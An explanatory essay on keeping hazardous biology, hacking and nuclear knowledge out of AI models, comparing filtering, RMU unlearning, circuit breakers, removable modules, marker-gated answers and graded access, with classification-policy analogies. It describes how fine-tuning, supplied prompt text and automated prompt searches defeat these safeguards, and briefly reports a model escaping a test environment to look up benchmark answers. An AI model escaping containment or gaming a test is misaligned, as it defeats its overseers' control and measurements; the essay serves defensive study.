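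Nobody has sorted dangerous text as conveniently as the proxy text EleutherAI used, which specialists had already collected for a project that cost more than $200,000, including its tests. EleutherAI thought that producing good data for an attack might take tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help. If the data cost $20,000 and the computing $50, the computing would be about 0.25% of the total. Truly hazardous material could be harder to collect than the proxy, because the collector would need to understand it well enough to recognize mistakes.

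This is the strongest argument that filtering text can provide a useful delay, but it rests on a guess. EleutherAI noted that researchers do not know how carefully the data must be prepared for fine-tuning to work. If a few hundred ordinary papers are enough, as they were for predicting medical text, the data would cost very little. No one seems to have repeated the attack with data that an amateur collected.

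Where developers and governments try to impose secrecy also matters. Restricting scarce data may protect a model better than any change to the model itself. Maiwald and colleagues considered their results encouraging on this point, because a model that had not been trained on a viral family's sequences did not simply infer that family's properties from others. But most of the relevant sequences are already public, so restrictions could protect mainly new data, such as the unpublished results that *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes to control.

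### A worst case and a weak filter

Developers of open-weight models have begun to run their own tests before release. In August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous its open model gpt-oss could become if someone deliberately retrained it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Eric Wallace and colleagues, describes the results. OpenAI had already filtered the model's training data with filters reused from GPT-4o. For biology, the researchers trained the model by trial and error on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it to solve security puzzles in a coding environment.

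The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed-weight OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both areas. It was slightly better at biology than existing open models but did not substantially advance what open models could do. OpenAI took these results into account when it decided to release gpt-oss.

This was a marginal test, in the sense used earlier, because it measured what an attacker would gain over the models already available. It was also more realistic than fine-tuning on a fixed set of papers, since a real attacker can search the web. But OpenAI did not publish a comparison with an unfiltered gpt-oss, so outsiders cannot tell whether the filter made the attack harder. OpenAI's conclusion also depended on which other models were available in August 2025 and on which methods its staff thought of.

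In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI provided a direct comparison with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed hacking data from the training corpus and from the simulated tasks the model learned from by trial and error, but kept general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want an open release to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability."

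Moonshot tested both versions on its own unpublished set of tasks, in which a model has to find and exploit flaws in real software. The version without these cuts solved 90.5 percent, and the released version 81.0 percent. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that the previous model, K3, solved 33.3 percent. The cuts therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3:

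(90.5 − 81.0) / (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 0.17

One likely reason is that finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as writing and repairing programs, and Moonshot wanted to keep that skill. Another is that the company made the cuts after K3's pretraining. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with a great deal of further training. If K3's pretraining data covered hacking, filtering the later data would not have removed that knowledge.

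Even so, the cuts may have achieved Moonshot's modest aim. By Moonshot's count, a rival open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek solved 85.7 percent of the tasks. An uncut Kimi would have been the better open model for hacking, but the released one scored below its rival. This limits what the release added to the tools already available, but only for as long as the cuts last. Moonshot's published scores are for the model as released, not for a version fine-tuned on the missing data. The cuts may also hurt defenders, since Moonshot itself argues that open models help organizations find flaws in their own neglected software.

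### Models that look things up

An attacker may be able to supply the knowledge in the prompt instead of putting it back into the weights. EleutherAI's filtered models could answer questions on specialist biology when the prompt contained an abstract with the answer. Circuit breaking, a way of altering a trained model that the next section explains, made the abstracts much less useful to the models. But when EleutherAI both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstract, every defense failed.

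EleutherAI argues that a person could look up the same abstract directly, which assumes that finding the page is most of the work. An *agent*, a model that can use tools and carry out a long series of steps, can also read hundreds of pages, compare them, notice what is missing and search again. In the earlier notation, the public page already counts toward p₀, the probability of an attack without the model. The agent raises p₁ if it can do work that the attacker could not do alone, even though all its sources are public.

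Some models look for missing information without being told to. Constantin reports that in August 2026 Moonshot's K3 escaped a restricted test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. Filtering the training data can keep those answers out of a model's weights, but it doesn't affect what the model reads after training.

Coding agents can also make fine-tuning easier. Maiwald and colleagues noted that some people who might want to undo a filter lack the skill to fine-tune a language model. An agent could write and run the training program for them, and perhaps help collect and sort the data, which EleutherAI expected to be the expensive part. The $80 for renting a processor would hardly change, but it was never the main obstacle for text. Filtering will delay these people for less time as models supply more of the expertise they lack.

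Kyle O'Brien, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, came to a similar view in the autumn of 2026. He worried that his paper had been too optimistic. He wrote that it had emphasized what filtering could do, when it should have emphasized that filtering alone is not enough for an open-weight model, because an attacker can fine-tune the model or supply it with the missing text. He also withdrew the argument about search tools, which he thought relied too heavily on what chatbots could do in the summer of 2025. Agents that ran his experiments around the clock helped him enormously, even though he already knew how to program.

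O'Brien did not retract the experimental finding that filtering kept the models from learning the material. He thought aggressive filtering might work for a time, but he doubted that it would hold as models improved and was concerned that companies were treating it as a complete solution. He considered Moonshot's results weak. He urged developers of open models to invest in ways to stop a model from learning the withheld knowledge later or reasoning about it when someone supplies it. He believed that nobody yet knew how to do this and that scaling up existing methods would not be enough.

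## Unlearning, separable knowledge and graded access

To limit what a model tells people, a developer can leave text out of the training data, or train on everything and try to remove some of the knowledge afterward, confine it to a part of the network that can be switched off, or offer it only to approved users. Governments have tried something similar to each of these last three methods by classifying records that were already public, dividing secrets into compartments, and requiring each reader to have a clearance and a need to know.

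### Taking back public records

*Retroactive classification* means declaring information secret after the government has officially released it. As Abel recounts in *Do You Have to Keep the Government's Secrets?* (2015), Jimmy Carter banned the practice, Ronald Reagan allowed it, Bill Clinton banned it again, and George W. Bush and Barack Obama allowed it. One of Bush's conditions was that the agency could reasonably expect to recover the information.

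That is often impossible. The Justice Department once gave the journalist James Bamford 250 pages about illegal wiretapping by the National Security Agency. Two years later, under Reagan, it declared the pages classified and told him he had a duty to return them. Bamford published the information in a book, and nobody prosecuted him.

Agencies tried the same thing on a much larger scale at the National Archives. In December 2005 the historian Matthew Aid complained that records he knew to be public were disappearing from the open shelves. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) found that ten separate efforts, the first begun in 1999, had removed at least 25,315 records. The Air Force alone had picked out 17,702 of them. The agencies mostly argued that they were correcting the mistakes of other officials, who had released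 the agencies' secrets without asking them.

The auditors examined 1,353 of the records and concluded that 64 percent clearly met the standard for secrecy, 24 percent clearly did not, and 12 percent were questionable. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had classified many previously unclassified documents, often fifty years after they were written, only because the list of recipients included a CIA official's name. Other withdrawn records dealt with matters that the government had already described in its published histories.

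The CIA also withdrew harmless records on purpose. It removed 3,147 records from one State Department collection, but had initially selected only about half of them. When it reviewed that half, it proposed keeping less than 1 percent entirely secret and releasing 32 percent in full. It instead withheld the entire half, along with a similar number of unclassified records, so that nobody could tell which ones mattered. A developer might likewise filter a whole field to hide which parts of it are hazardous.

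The National Archives had signed secret agreements with the CIA and the Air Force about some of these withdrawals. After the audit, the agencies agreed to tell the public whenever they withdrew records for secrecy and how many they withdrew. The Information Security Oversight Office warned that withdrawing an old record could increase the damage by drawing attention to it.

Abel observes that retroactive classification removes a document from public debate but does not stop adversaries from reading it. In 2000, for example, an auditor gave Congress about fifty recommendations for testing the national missile defense system, and Congress printed them in its public record. The Defense Department later classified them. Anyone abroad could still read the recommendations, but a House subcommittee could no longer discuss them in open session.

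Unlearning is also a correction made after the fact. The resemblance is closest when a developer publishes an unlearned version of a model whose weights it has already released, because anyone who wants the knowledge can keep using the old version. Unlearning has a better chance when the weights have never left the developer's servers, but it will work only if it removes the knowledge.

### How RMU changes a model

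Text passes through a language model in a series of layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, which the next layer uses as its input. *Representation misdirection for unlearning*, or RMU, scrambles these numbers when the model reads hazardous text. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, published it along with their test of proxy knowledge. It works as follows:

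1. The developer collects a *forget set* of hazardous text and a *retain set* of harmless text. For biology, Li and colleagues used papers on the subjects of their test questions as the forget set and Wikipedia articles as the retain set.
2. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and chooses one layer to work on.
3. When the model reads hazardous text, the training software measures how far the numbers at that layer, h, are from a meaningless target. The target is a random direction, u, multiplied by a large constant, c.
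4. When the model reads harmless text, the software measures how far its numbers are from those of the frozen copy.
5. The software adjusts the weights of the chosen layer and the two before it to make the weighted sum of both distances as small as possible:

L = ‖h(hazardous) − c·u‖² + α‖h(harmless) − h_frozen(harmless)‖²

A larger α protects harmless knowledge better but weakens the unlearning. After training, hazardous text produces numbers that the later layers cannot use, so the model answers at random or writes gibberish.

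In an early version of the paper, Li and colleagues called the method CUT and used a more meaningful target. They prompted the model with "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at", each followed by a hazardous subject, and subtracted the model's activations for the second prompt from those for the first. This gave them a direction that should lead from expertise toward ignorance.

This version lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the hazardous biology questions from 65.5 to 29.3 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0. But the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues explained that the retain set, made up of Wikipedia articles, did not specify exactly which biology to keep. They had also collected harmless biology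 papers, but the method worked better when the retain set was very different from the text to be forgotten.

The unlearning held up well against prompts designed to get around it. An automated search took under 50 steps to find a prompt that extracted a hazardous answer from an ordinary 34-billion-parameter model, but had found none that worked on the unlearned model after 2,500 steps. The test covered only one biology question and one computer security question, and the attacker could change only the prompt.

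### How circuit breaking works

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) built on RMU. They wanted to interrupt a model while it was producing a harmful answer, whatever the prompt. Like RMU, their method uses a harmful set and a retain set, but instead of using a random target, it makes the model's internal activations on harmful text as unrelated as possible to what they were before.

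The measure of relatedness is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In an invented example with only two numbers, suppose the original model produces (3, 4) for a harmful sentence. If training changes this to (4, −3), the similarity is

(3 × 4 + 4 × (−3)) / (5 × 5) = 0

On harmful text, the training software pushes the similarity down to zero but no lower. On harmless text, it keeps the numbers close to the originals, as RMU does. Nearly all the emphasis is on disrupting harmful text at first, but the two aims count equally by the end. The software trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

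The method was hard to apply to models that already refuse harmful requests, because a model that refuses never reaches the internal state the method is supposed to disrupt. Zou and colleagues solved this by deleting the requests from some training examples and keeping only the harmful answers.

They then tried a range of attacks, most of them using manipulated prompts. On average, these produced harmful answers from Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, 38.1 percent of the time before circuit breaking and 3.8 percent afterward. Circuit breaking had almost no effect on the model's general abilities. It was designed to stop harmful output, so these results do not show that it removes knowledge.

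### What a little fine-tuning brings back

Neither unlearning nor data filtering lasts long once an attacker can change the weights. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed biology knowledge from small models trained on Wikipedia, then fine-tuned them to restore it. The model unlearned with RMU had fully recovered after 50 steps, or 13 million tokens of biology. A model trained on strictly filtered data took 350 steps, or 92 million tokens.

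*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports similar results. An RMU version of a newer Llama model regained about 27 percentage points of accuracy on the hazardous questions after a modest amount of fine-tuning, and an adaptive variant regained 30. Some other methods damaged the models so badly that fine-tuning could restore little knowledge of any kind, which made them seem resistant to the attack. A developer who reports that an unlearned model is hard to retrain should therefore also report how well it still works.

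*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) has the clearest evidence that unlearning leaves knowledge in the weights. The researchers used methods closely related to RMU to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. Fine-tuning on a small number of relevant samples restored what the models had lost, while unrelated text did not. But fine-tuning on biology also restored knowledge of computer security. Biology papers cannot have taught a model about hacking, so that knowledge must still have been in the weights. Similarly, an archive that withdraws a record still has it in storage. This is safe enough while outsiders cannot enter the storage room, but an open-weight release gives outsiders access to the knowledge that remains in the model.

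Researchers are trying to make unlearning last longer. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that further training easily reverses RMU because RMU mostly alters the dominant patterns in a model's internal activity, and it proposes altering minor patterns instead. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) changes how the training software adjusts the weights. After retraining on a tenth of the removed text, models unlearned this way revealed less of it than other unlearned models did, and the best stayed close to a model that had never seen the text. Both methods are recent, and outsiders have had little time to attack them.

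That matters because defenders' own tests have often been too lenient. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that papers on such defenses often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that even the best fail within several hundred. They tested 21 open-weight models, including one with circuit breakers, against a range of alterations. For every model, at least one alteration removed the safeguards while leaving most of the model's general ability intact. They measured whether the models would still refuse harmful requests, so the result applies more directly to circuit breaking than to RMU.

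### Putting hazardous knowledge in a removable part

The microbiologist in the earlier example moved her two Secret pages into an addendum so the rest of her report could circulate. Agencies do this on a larger scale with *compartments*, bodies of secret information that each require separate permission. If developers could make a model store hazardous knowledge in one place, they could delete that part and release the rest.

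Knowledge does not normally collect in one place, so the developer has to arrange this during pretraining. Shilov and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellows program, reserved a small part of the network for the purpose. In their Wikipedia experiment, this was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer, two kinds of component that process the text. They sorted the training text into three groups and handled each differently:

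| Text | What the model uses to read it | Which weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | The whole network | Only the reserved part |
| Labelled harmless | Everything except the reserved part | Everything except the reserved part |
| Uncertain or unlabelled | The whole network | All of them |

Training on the harmless group teaches the rest of the network to work without the reserved weights. When training ends, the developer sets those weights to zero.

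The main advantage of knowledge localization over filtering is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. If a filter misses a hazardous page, the model can learn everything on it. With knowledge localization, the part of the model reserved for hazardous knowledge is already the best at predicting such text, so a missed page mostly changes the weights in that part, which the developer later deletes.

To measure this, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled amount. This share was smaller in larger models.

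In models trained on Wikipedia, knowledge localization removed more biology knowledge than either a strict or a lenient filter at the same level of general ability. It also withstood 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same number as strict filtering. But training took about 6 percent more computation to reach the same general ability, and some of the resistance to fine-tuning may come from the model being slightly worse overall. The largest model had only 254 million parameters, too few for a meaningful score on tests of hazardous knowledge, so the researchers measured only how well it predicted text. They also expect the method to fail, as filtering does, when a user puts the missing information in the prompt.

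*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several compartments. The method adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the network. Training on virology text updates the virology module and sometimes the shared core, but never the modules for other subjects. One model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which represented a company's private code. Switching off a module removes most of what the model learned about its subject.

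Because a developer can switch each module on or off separately, four modules allow 2⁴ = 16 versions of a model from a single training run. With filtering, each version would need its own run. The researchers compared five versions and reported a fivefold saving in training. In an experiment on stories about different topics, the modular model did nearly as well as separately filtered ones:

| Stories tested | Separately filtered models | One modular model |
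|---|---|---|
| General topics | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Topics it should keep | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| One topic it should lose | 0.65 | 0.61 |

A score of 0.65 means the model predicts the text as well as an ordinary model 65 percent of the way through training. The last row is high for both because a model can learn much of the same language from stories on other topics.

Roland and colleagues trained models with up to 5 billion parameters, and the gap between the subjects a model kept and those it lost widened with size, as with filtering. But the researchers' fine-tuning attack used only about half a million tokens, and they expect a more persistent attacker could restore some of the knowledge.

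The modules also make the complete model more valuable to a thief, because one file contains all the hazardous knowledge that filtering would have kept out of the weights. Agencies have the same problem with the vault that holds their compartments.

### Keeping the knowledge but tying it to a marker

A spokesperson who knows a secret can avoid it more precisely than one who knows only that some subjects are sensitive. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, apply similar reasoning to models. They argue that removing hazardous knowledge makes a model worse at telling which questions to refuse. Their method, *token inoculation*, deliberately teaches a model the hazardous answers, but only after a special marker that the provider controls:

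1. A program scores every sentence in a collection of biology papers by how closely its wording resembles a list of hazardous terms. It puts the marker in front of the high-scoring sentences, which were 40.5 percent of the total.
2. The developer continues the model's pretraining on these papers and on harmless text. The model reads the marker but never learns to write it.
3. During fine-tuning, the model sees 2,000 hazardous questions with the marker followed by the answer. It also sees some of the same questions without the marker, followed by a refusal.
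4. The provider runs the model without the marker, so the model refuses.

The researchers compared their method with RMU and with ordinary refusal training on a 14-billion-parameter model. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. The general questions covered biology, virology and subjects outside science.

| Version | Hazardous biology | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2 | 79.7 |
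| Token inoculation | 17.9 | 74.2 |
| RMU | 22.9 | 72.7 |
| Refusal training | 1.9 | 47.9 |

Scores can fall below the 25 percent expected from guessing because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Refusal training made the model safest on this measure, but also made it refuse much harmless material.

When the model had to write its own answers, the version trained with token inoculation refused 88 percent of the hazardous questions. The RMU version almost never refused and usually gave a wrong answer. Even a wrong answer can contain usable details, and at least one of three AI judges found some in 13.8 percent of RMU's answers, compared with 6.9 percent for token inoculation.

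Lee and colleagues tested their explanation by varying how many of the hazardous answers in the fine-tuning data were correct. Across 24 runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively (a moderate correlation of 0.54). Still, the inoculated model refused 30 percent of ordinary virology questions when it had to write its own answers. The method also worked less well on a smaller Llama model, which lost more than a fifth of its score on the general questions.

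A user who types the marker gains nothing, because the model then refuses slightly more often. But the provider's software can put the marker at the start of the model's answer, and so could anyone with the weights. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for models that run on a provider's servers, and not for open-weight models.

### Different models for different users

In principle, a provider could have its servers add the marker for approved scientists. All the methods described so far raise the question of who should get the withheld knowledge. Governments answer it by requiring a clearance and a need to know.

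Kyle O'Brien proposed something like a security clearance in his reply to Anthropic's explanation of why it did not rely on filtering. A developer would train a model on filtered data and then make two versions of it. The general version, for more than 99 percent of users, might know as much biology as a first-year doctoral student. The developer would train the second version further on the text it had filtered out and offer it only to registered users, such as biologists. The plan is workable because it is easy to teach a filtered model what it missed, although this is a weakness in an open-weight release. Li and colleagues had suggested a similar plan for unlearning in 2024, in which approved virologists and security professionals would use the model as it was before unlearning.

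The second model may not be as good as one trained on the sensitive text from the start. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that knowledge added after pretraining may be less effective, and suggest keeping two versions of a localized model, one with the reserved part and one without. Running a separate model for a few thousand specialists is also inefficient, which is one argument for switchable modules. Modules also come closer to need-to-know access, since a plant virologist could have the virology module without the one on nuclear physics.

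Some knowledge may be too dangerous even for registered users. *BioTIER* recommends that developers delete text relevant to catastrophic risks from pretraining data and have models refuse questions about the same material from everyone except researchers testing the filter. Verified scientists whose institutions supervise them could ask about a second, less dangerous group of subjects, with limits on certain closely regulated pathogens. Anyone could ask about the ordinary biology in the benchmark.

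The practical obstacle is verifying applicants. If a service had 100 million users and 1 percent applied, it would have to verify a million people. *BioTIER* notes that systems for verifying scientists through their institutions exist in related fields, but that nobody has systematically used them for AI and biosecurity. Verification also cannot rule out betrayal, since the spy Klaus Fuchs had official permission to work at Los Alamos. But a provider at least has records of what each user asked and can close an account.

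### Levels for biological data

Access controls matter even more for models that read DNA or proteins. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that these models cannot recognize a user's intent or refuse a request. It also reports that the protein model ESM3 could often reconstruct known hazardous proteins from partial information, even though its developers had removed such sequences from the training data. The review recommends several levels of access, ranging from open weights to access for vetted researchers to models that stay on a company's servers.

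*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* would apply the controls earlier, to newly created data that such a model might learn from. It proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels:

| Level | Kind of data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All other biological data, the vast majority | Open, with optional monitoring |
| 1 | General makeup of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
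| 2 | Traits of animal viruses, such as their ability to cross between species | Confirmed identity |
| 3 | Traits of viruses that infect people, such as transmissibility | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | Variants of possible pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than known forms | Screening in advance |

Confirming someone's identity at level 2 resembles part of a clearance check, and approving a particular use at level 3 is close to a need-to-know decision. Level 1 roughly matches what Evo 2's developers left out of its training data. But a filter removes such data from one model for everybody, while this system would let approved scientists keep training on it.

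At levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in a *trusted research environment*. They would send their programs to a secure computer that holds the data, and reviewers would check the results before releasing them. Scientists could train a model there, but they could not take its weights away if it was trained on highly hazardous data. Health researchers in England already analyze patient records this way, though not for large-scale AI training.

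Delay is a drawback of such systems. The paper notes that committees at the National Institutes of Health, which control access to human genetic data, can take months to answer a request. It recommends guaranteeing deadlines and lifting the restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a major outbreak.

The plan also assumes that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are the most dangerous data, but some models already predict how well a virus will thrive from its genetic sequence alone. If such models become common, the levels will need revision.

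### Choosing among the methods

The table compares the methods with filtering. The third column covers the case where a developer has removed something useful by mistake, and the last covers the case where an attacker has the weights.

| Method | Main cost | Correcting a mistaken removal | Loss of useful knowledge | Fitness for open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Little extra computation, but a new pretraining run if the definition of hazard changes much | Train further on the missing text | Depends on how broad the filter is | Good, though fine-tuning can undo it |
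| RMU | A short round of fine-tuning | Return to the original model | Small overall, severe in neighboring subjects | Poor |
| Circuit breaking | A short round of training | Remove the added weights | Small on general tests | Poor alone |
| Localization or modules | About 6 percent more computation for localization, and a more complicated pretraining run | Restore the deleted part from a saved copy | Similar to filtering | Good if the developer deletes the part before release |
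| Token inoculation | Further training on marked text | Change the marking and train again | Small in the largest models, but many refusals in virology | None |
| Graded access to models | Checking users and running more than one version | Approve the user | Little for approved users, more for everyone else | None for the restricted version |

A developer that keeps its weights private has little reason to delete hazardous knowledge permanently. It can switch modules on for approved users, screen everyone's requests, and correct a mistake without another pretraining run. The main argument for filtering such a model's training data is the risk of theft, since every alternative leaves a copy of the model with the hazardous knowledge on the company's servers.

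For an open-weight model, filtering and deleting a module are the only methods here that remove most of the hazardous knowledge before release, and deletion has been tested less. RMU is a poor substitute for either, because the knowledge stays in the weights. Circuit breaking is more useful as an addition to filtering, because EleutherAI found that filtering gives limited protection when the prompt contains hazardous text.

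All these methods still require somebody to decide which knowledge is hazardous. RMU needs a forget set, token inoculation needs a threshold for its marker, and graded access needs a list of what registered scientists may see. Knowledge localization can work even when the developer misses many hazardous pages, but only if the existing labels describe the right subject.

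## Who writes the rules, who checks them and when they expire

Officials with original classification authority write the guides that other employees follow. A guide must list the secret facts and their classification levels, name the responsible official, give the reasons for secrecy, and set a date or event that ends it. With a good guide, a junior employee can reach the same decision as the official who wrote it. An AI developer's word list or filter classifier serves a similar purpose, so the guides' track record and the way officials correct them are relevant to filtering training data.

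### What inspectors found in the guides

In fiscal year 2024, ISOO inspected nine guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds military research. Eight failed at least one requirement. Two lacked a signature or the name of the proper official, two did not give a level for every fact, and one did not properly specify when secrecy would end. Three gave no specific reasons or left too much of the decision to the reader. People who use such a guide in effect make original classification decisions that most of them have no authority to make.

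A complete guide doesn't help if employees don't use it, and at one agency none of the employees ISOO interviewed used the guide or knew that it existed. The faults ISOO counted in the nine guides were omissions, which don't show that the guides were outdated, although the trade publication ClearanceJobs summarized the findings as guides that were "missing, outdated, or just sloppy". Nine guides are also too few to represent the thousands in use.

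Executive Order 13526 addresses outdated guides by requiring agencies to review all their classification guidance periodically. In 2010 the Federation of American Scientists thought that agencies could eliminate many obsolete secrets this way if they took the reviews seriously. The first reviews ended in 2012, and some of the results were administrative. The Navy set up a system for finding differences between its many guides, and the Justice Department wrote five new ones (Price, 2012). Both changes could make classification more consistent, but neither necessarily reduces how much information is classified.

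### Why a precise guide is sensitive

Suppose the guide for the microbiologist's airborne-pathogen sensor had the entry "Failure of the sensor in high humidity: Secret." Anyone who read it would learn the weakness. An entry covering "the conditions under which the sensor fails" reveals much less, but an engineer writing about condensation might not realize it applies. An agency can keep the precise version secret and circulate a vaguer one, but then people without access to the precise version have to guess what it covers.

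AI developers face the same choice with a filter's word list, and the documents a filter removes are even more sensitive. An attacker who wanted to restore a model's missing knowledge by fine-tuning would need a collection of relevant text, and assembling it may be the most expensive part of the attack. The documents the developer removed are such a collection, already sorted. Publishing the filter's classifier could also be dangerous, because anyone could run it on public web pages and keep those with the highest scores.

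EleutherAI withheld the documents its filters had removed, although it had worked only with proxy knowledge, but it published a random sample of 100 of the 6,178 terms on its word list. The sample includes "bioinformatics" and "hematopoiesis", the formation of blood cells. An attacker learns nothing from these words, but biologists can see from them how much ordinary science the list includes. A developer whose list is itself hazardous could publish only the harmless entries, though outsiders could not then judge the rest.

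If a developer filters a public corpus and publishes the filtered version, anyone can compare the two and recover every deleted page. To keep its deletions secret, a developer therefore has to keep the filtered corpus secret too, or start from a corpus that outsiders do not have.

### How Anthropic and the government built a nuclear classifier

A private developer can't by itself compile an accurate list of nuclear weapons information to filter. Restricted Data includes information that no official has yet seen, and an engineer without a clearance can't tell a real design detail from an amateur's mistake. Officials who can tell can't mark the dangerous pages on the web without confirming that they are accurate. The government made that error in the *Progressive* case, when it authenticated Howard Morland's article by trying to suppress it.

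The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) helped Anthropic without giving it such a list. Its staff first spent a year trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment. During that year, as Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported, President Joe Biden told the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings.

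From this testing the agency drew up a list of indicators that distinguish conversations about developing weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it. Anthropic used the indicators to build a program that scores users' conversations, and announced it in August 2025. The two sides divided the information as follows:

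| | Shared | Kept back |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA | Risk indicators, example prompts, and judgments of the program's scores | Classified information |
| Anthropic | Access to Claude, artificial prompts, and the program's scores | Users' conversations |

To test the program, Anthropic expanded the agency's examples into more than 300 artificial prompts (FedScoop, *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). It ran the prompts through the program and sent the scores to the agency, which checked whether they matched the intended labels. Anthropic then adjusted the program and repeated the process.

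In a preliminary test the program caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 96.2 percent. These figures also reveal roughly how many of the prompts were harmful. If h is that share, and every error was a missed harmful prompt, then

h × (1 − 0.948) = 1 − 0.962, so h ≈ 0.73

Only about 80 of the 300 prompts would have been harmless, too few to rule out a troublesome rate of false alarms. A program that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless conversations would have about a 45 percent chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. In a million harmless conversations, it would flag about 10,000.

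The program raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a limited share of real traffic, a step also described in Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing current events. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these conversations as harmless. The program also caught Anthropic's testers, who were sending deliberately dangerous prompts and did not know it was running. Anthropic concluded that the program worked well on real conversations but did not publish its error rates for them.

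A pretraining filter could use the same division of labor, but the artificial examples would need more care. Chen and colleagues' filter classifier did very well on artificial documents, but filtering with it did not make a trained model any less knowledgeable about the hazardous subject. An agency could reduce this risk by also checking the filter's decisions on a random sample of real web pages, on its own premises, and reporting only the total number of errors. The developer would then learn how well its filter worked without the agency identifying any page as accurate.

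### Reasons and challenges

A rule is easier to correct if the person who made it had to give a reason. The harm test requires officials to have a reason, but the inspections suggest that they do not always share it with the people who use their guides. An AI developer could do the equivalent by publishing its filtering criteria, with a short explanation of the harm that each category of text could do. It would not have to publish its word list.

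The criteria also have to be specific enough for two people to apply them the same way. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* criticizes existing research policies for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, but its own definitions of hazardous data use the same phrase. The paper acknowledges that experts would still have to turn its categories into objective rules, for example by listing particular viral families and amounts of data.

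Filtering criteria are incomplete without the threshold, the score at which the filter deletes a document. EleutherAI used a threshold of 0.0105 for the last part of its training data, which removed 4.96 percent of the documents in that part. At a threshold of 0.5, the same two-stage filter removed 2.02 percent. A developer could describe its categories in detail and still leave out a choice that more than doubles the number of deleted documents.

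People with access to a secret can challenge its classification, but few do. In 2024 only one challenge reached the interagency appeals panel. The panel upheld the National Security Agency's decision to classify the information but told the agency to mark more precisely which portions were secret, so even an unsuccessful challenge can narrow a rule. The main weakness of this process is that only insiders can bring a challenge, and doing so means questioning their own employer's judgment.

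A developer could let both staff and outsiders challenge entries on a word list in the same way. But a microbiologist has no way of knowing that a filter has deleted her report, so the developer could offer to tell scientists whether it had removed a paper they submitted. It would have to check identities and limit requests, because otherwise somebody could submit millions of pages and reconstruct the filter.

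A researcher whose paper is deleted from the training data may not care much, since people can still read it. Users have more reason to complain, for example when a model can't answer questions about viruses that infect tomatoes. A developer could learn more about which deletions do harm from reports of such gaps than from researchers' appeals.

Appeals matter more when a rule keeps scientists from data they need. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* cites complaints that the National Institutes of Health committees controlling genetic data sometimes make arbitrary decisions or seem to block disfavored research, and that scientists struggle to appeal. It proposes that an independent Pathogen Data Board write the rules. Lead scientists would classify their own projects before collecting data, and a committee would check each classification by a guaranteed deadline. The board itself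 would review the most worrying experiments, and scientists could appeal to a separate body. The plan covers only new data, so people affected by the filtering of existing web text could not use its appeals process.

### Automatic expiry

Secrecy is supposed to end on a set date even if nobody challenges it. In fiscal year 2011, agencies set a duration of ten years or less in 70 percent of original classification decisions, according to infoDOCKET's *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012). Permanent historical records that are still classified after 25 years are declassified automatically unless an agency acts to keep them secret. This is the rule's great advantage, because under most other procedures records stay secret until someone acts to release them.

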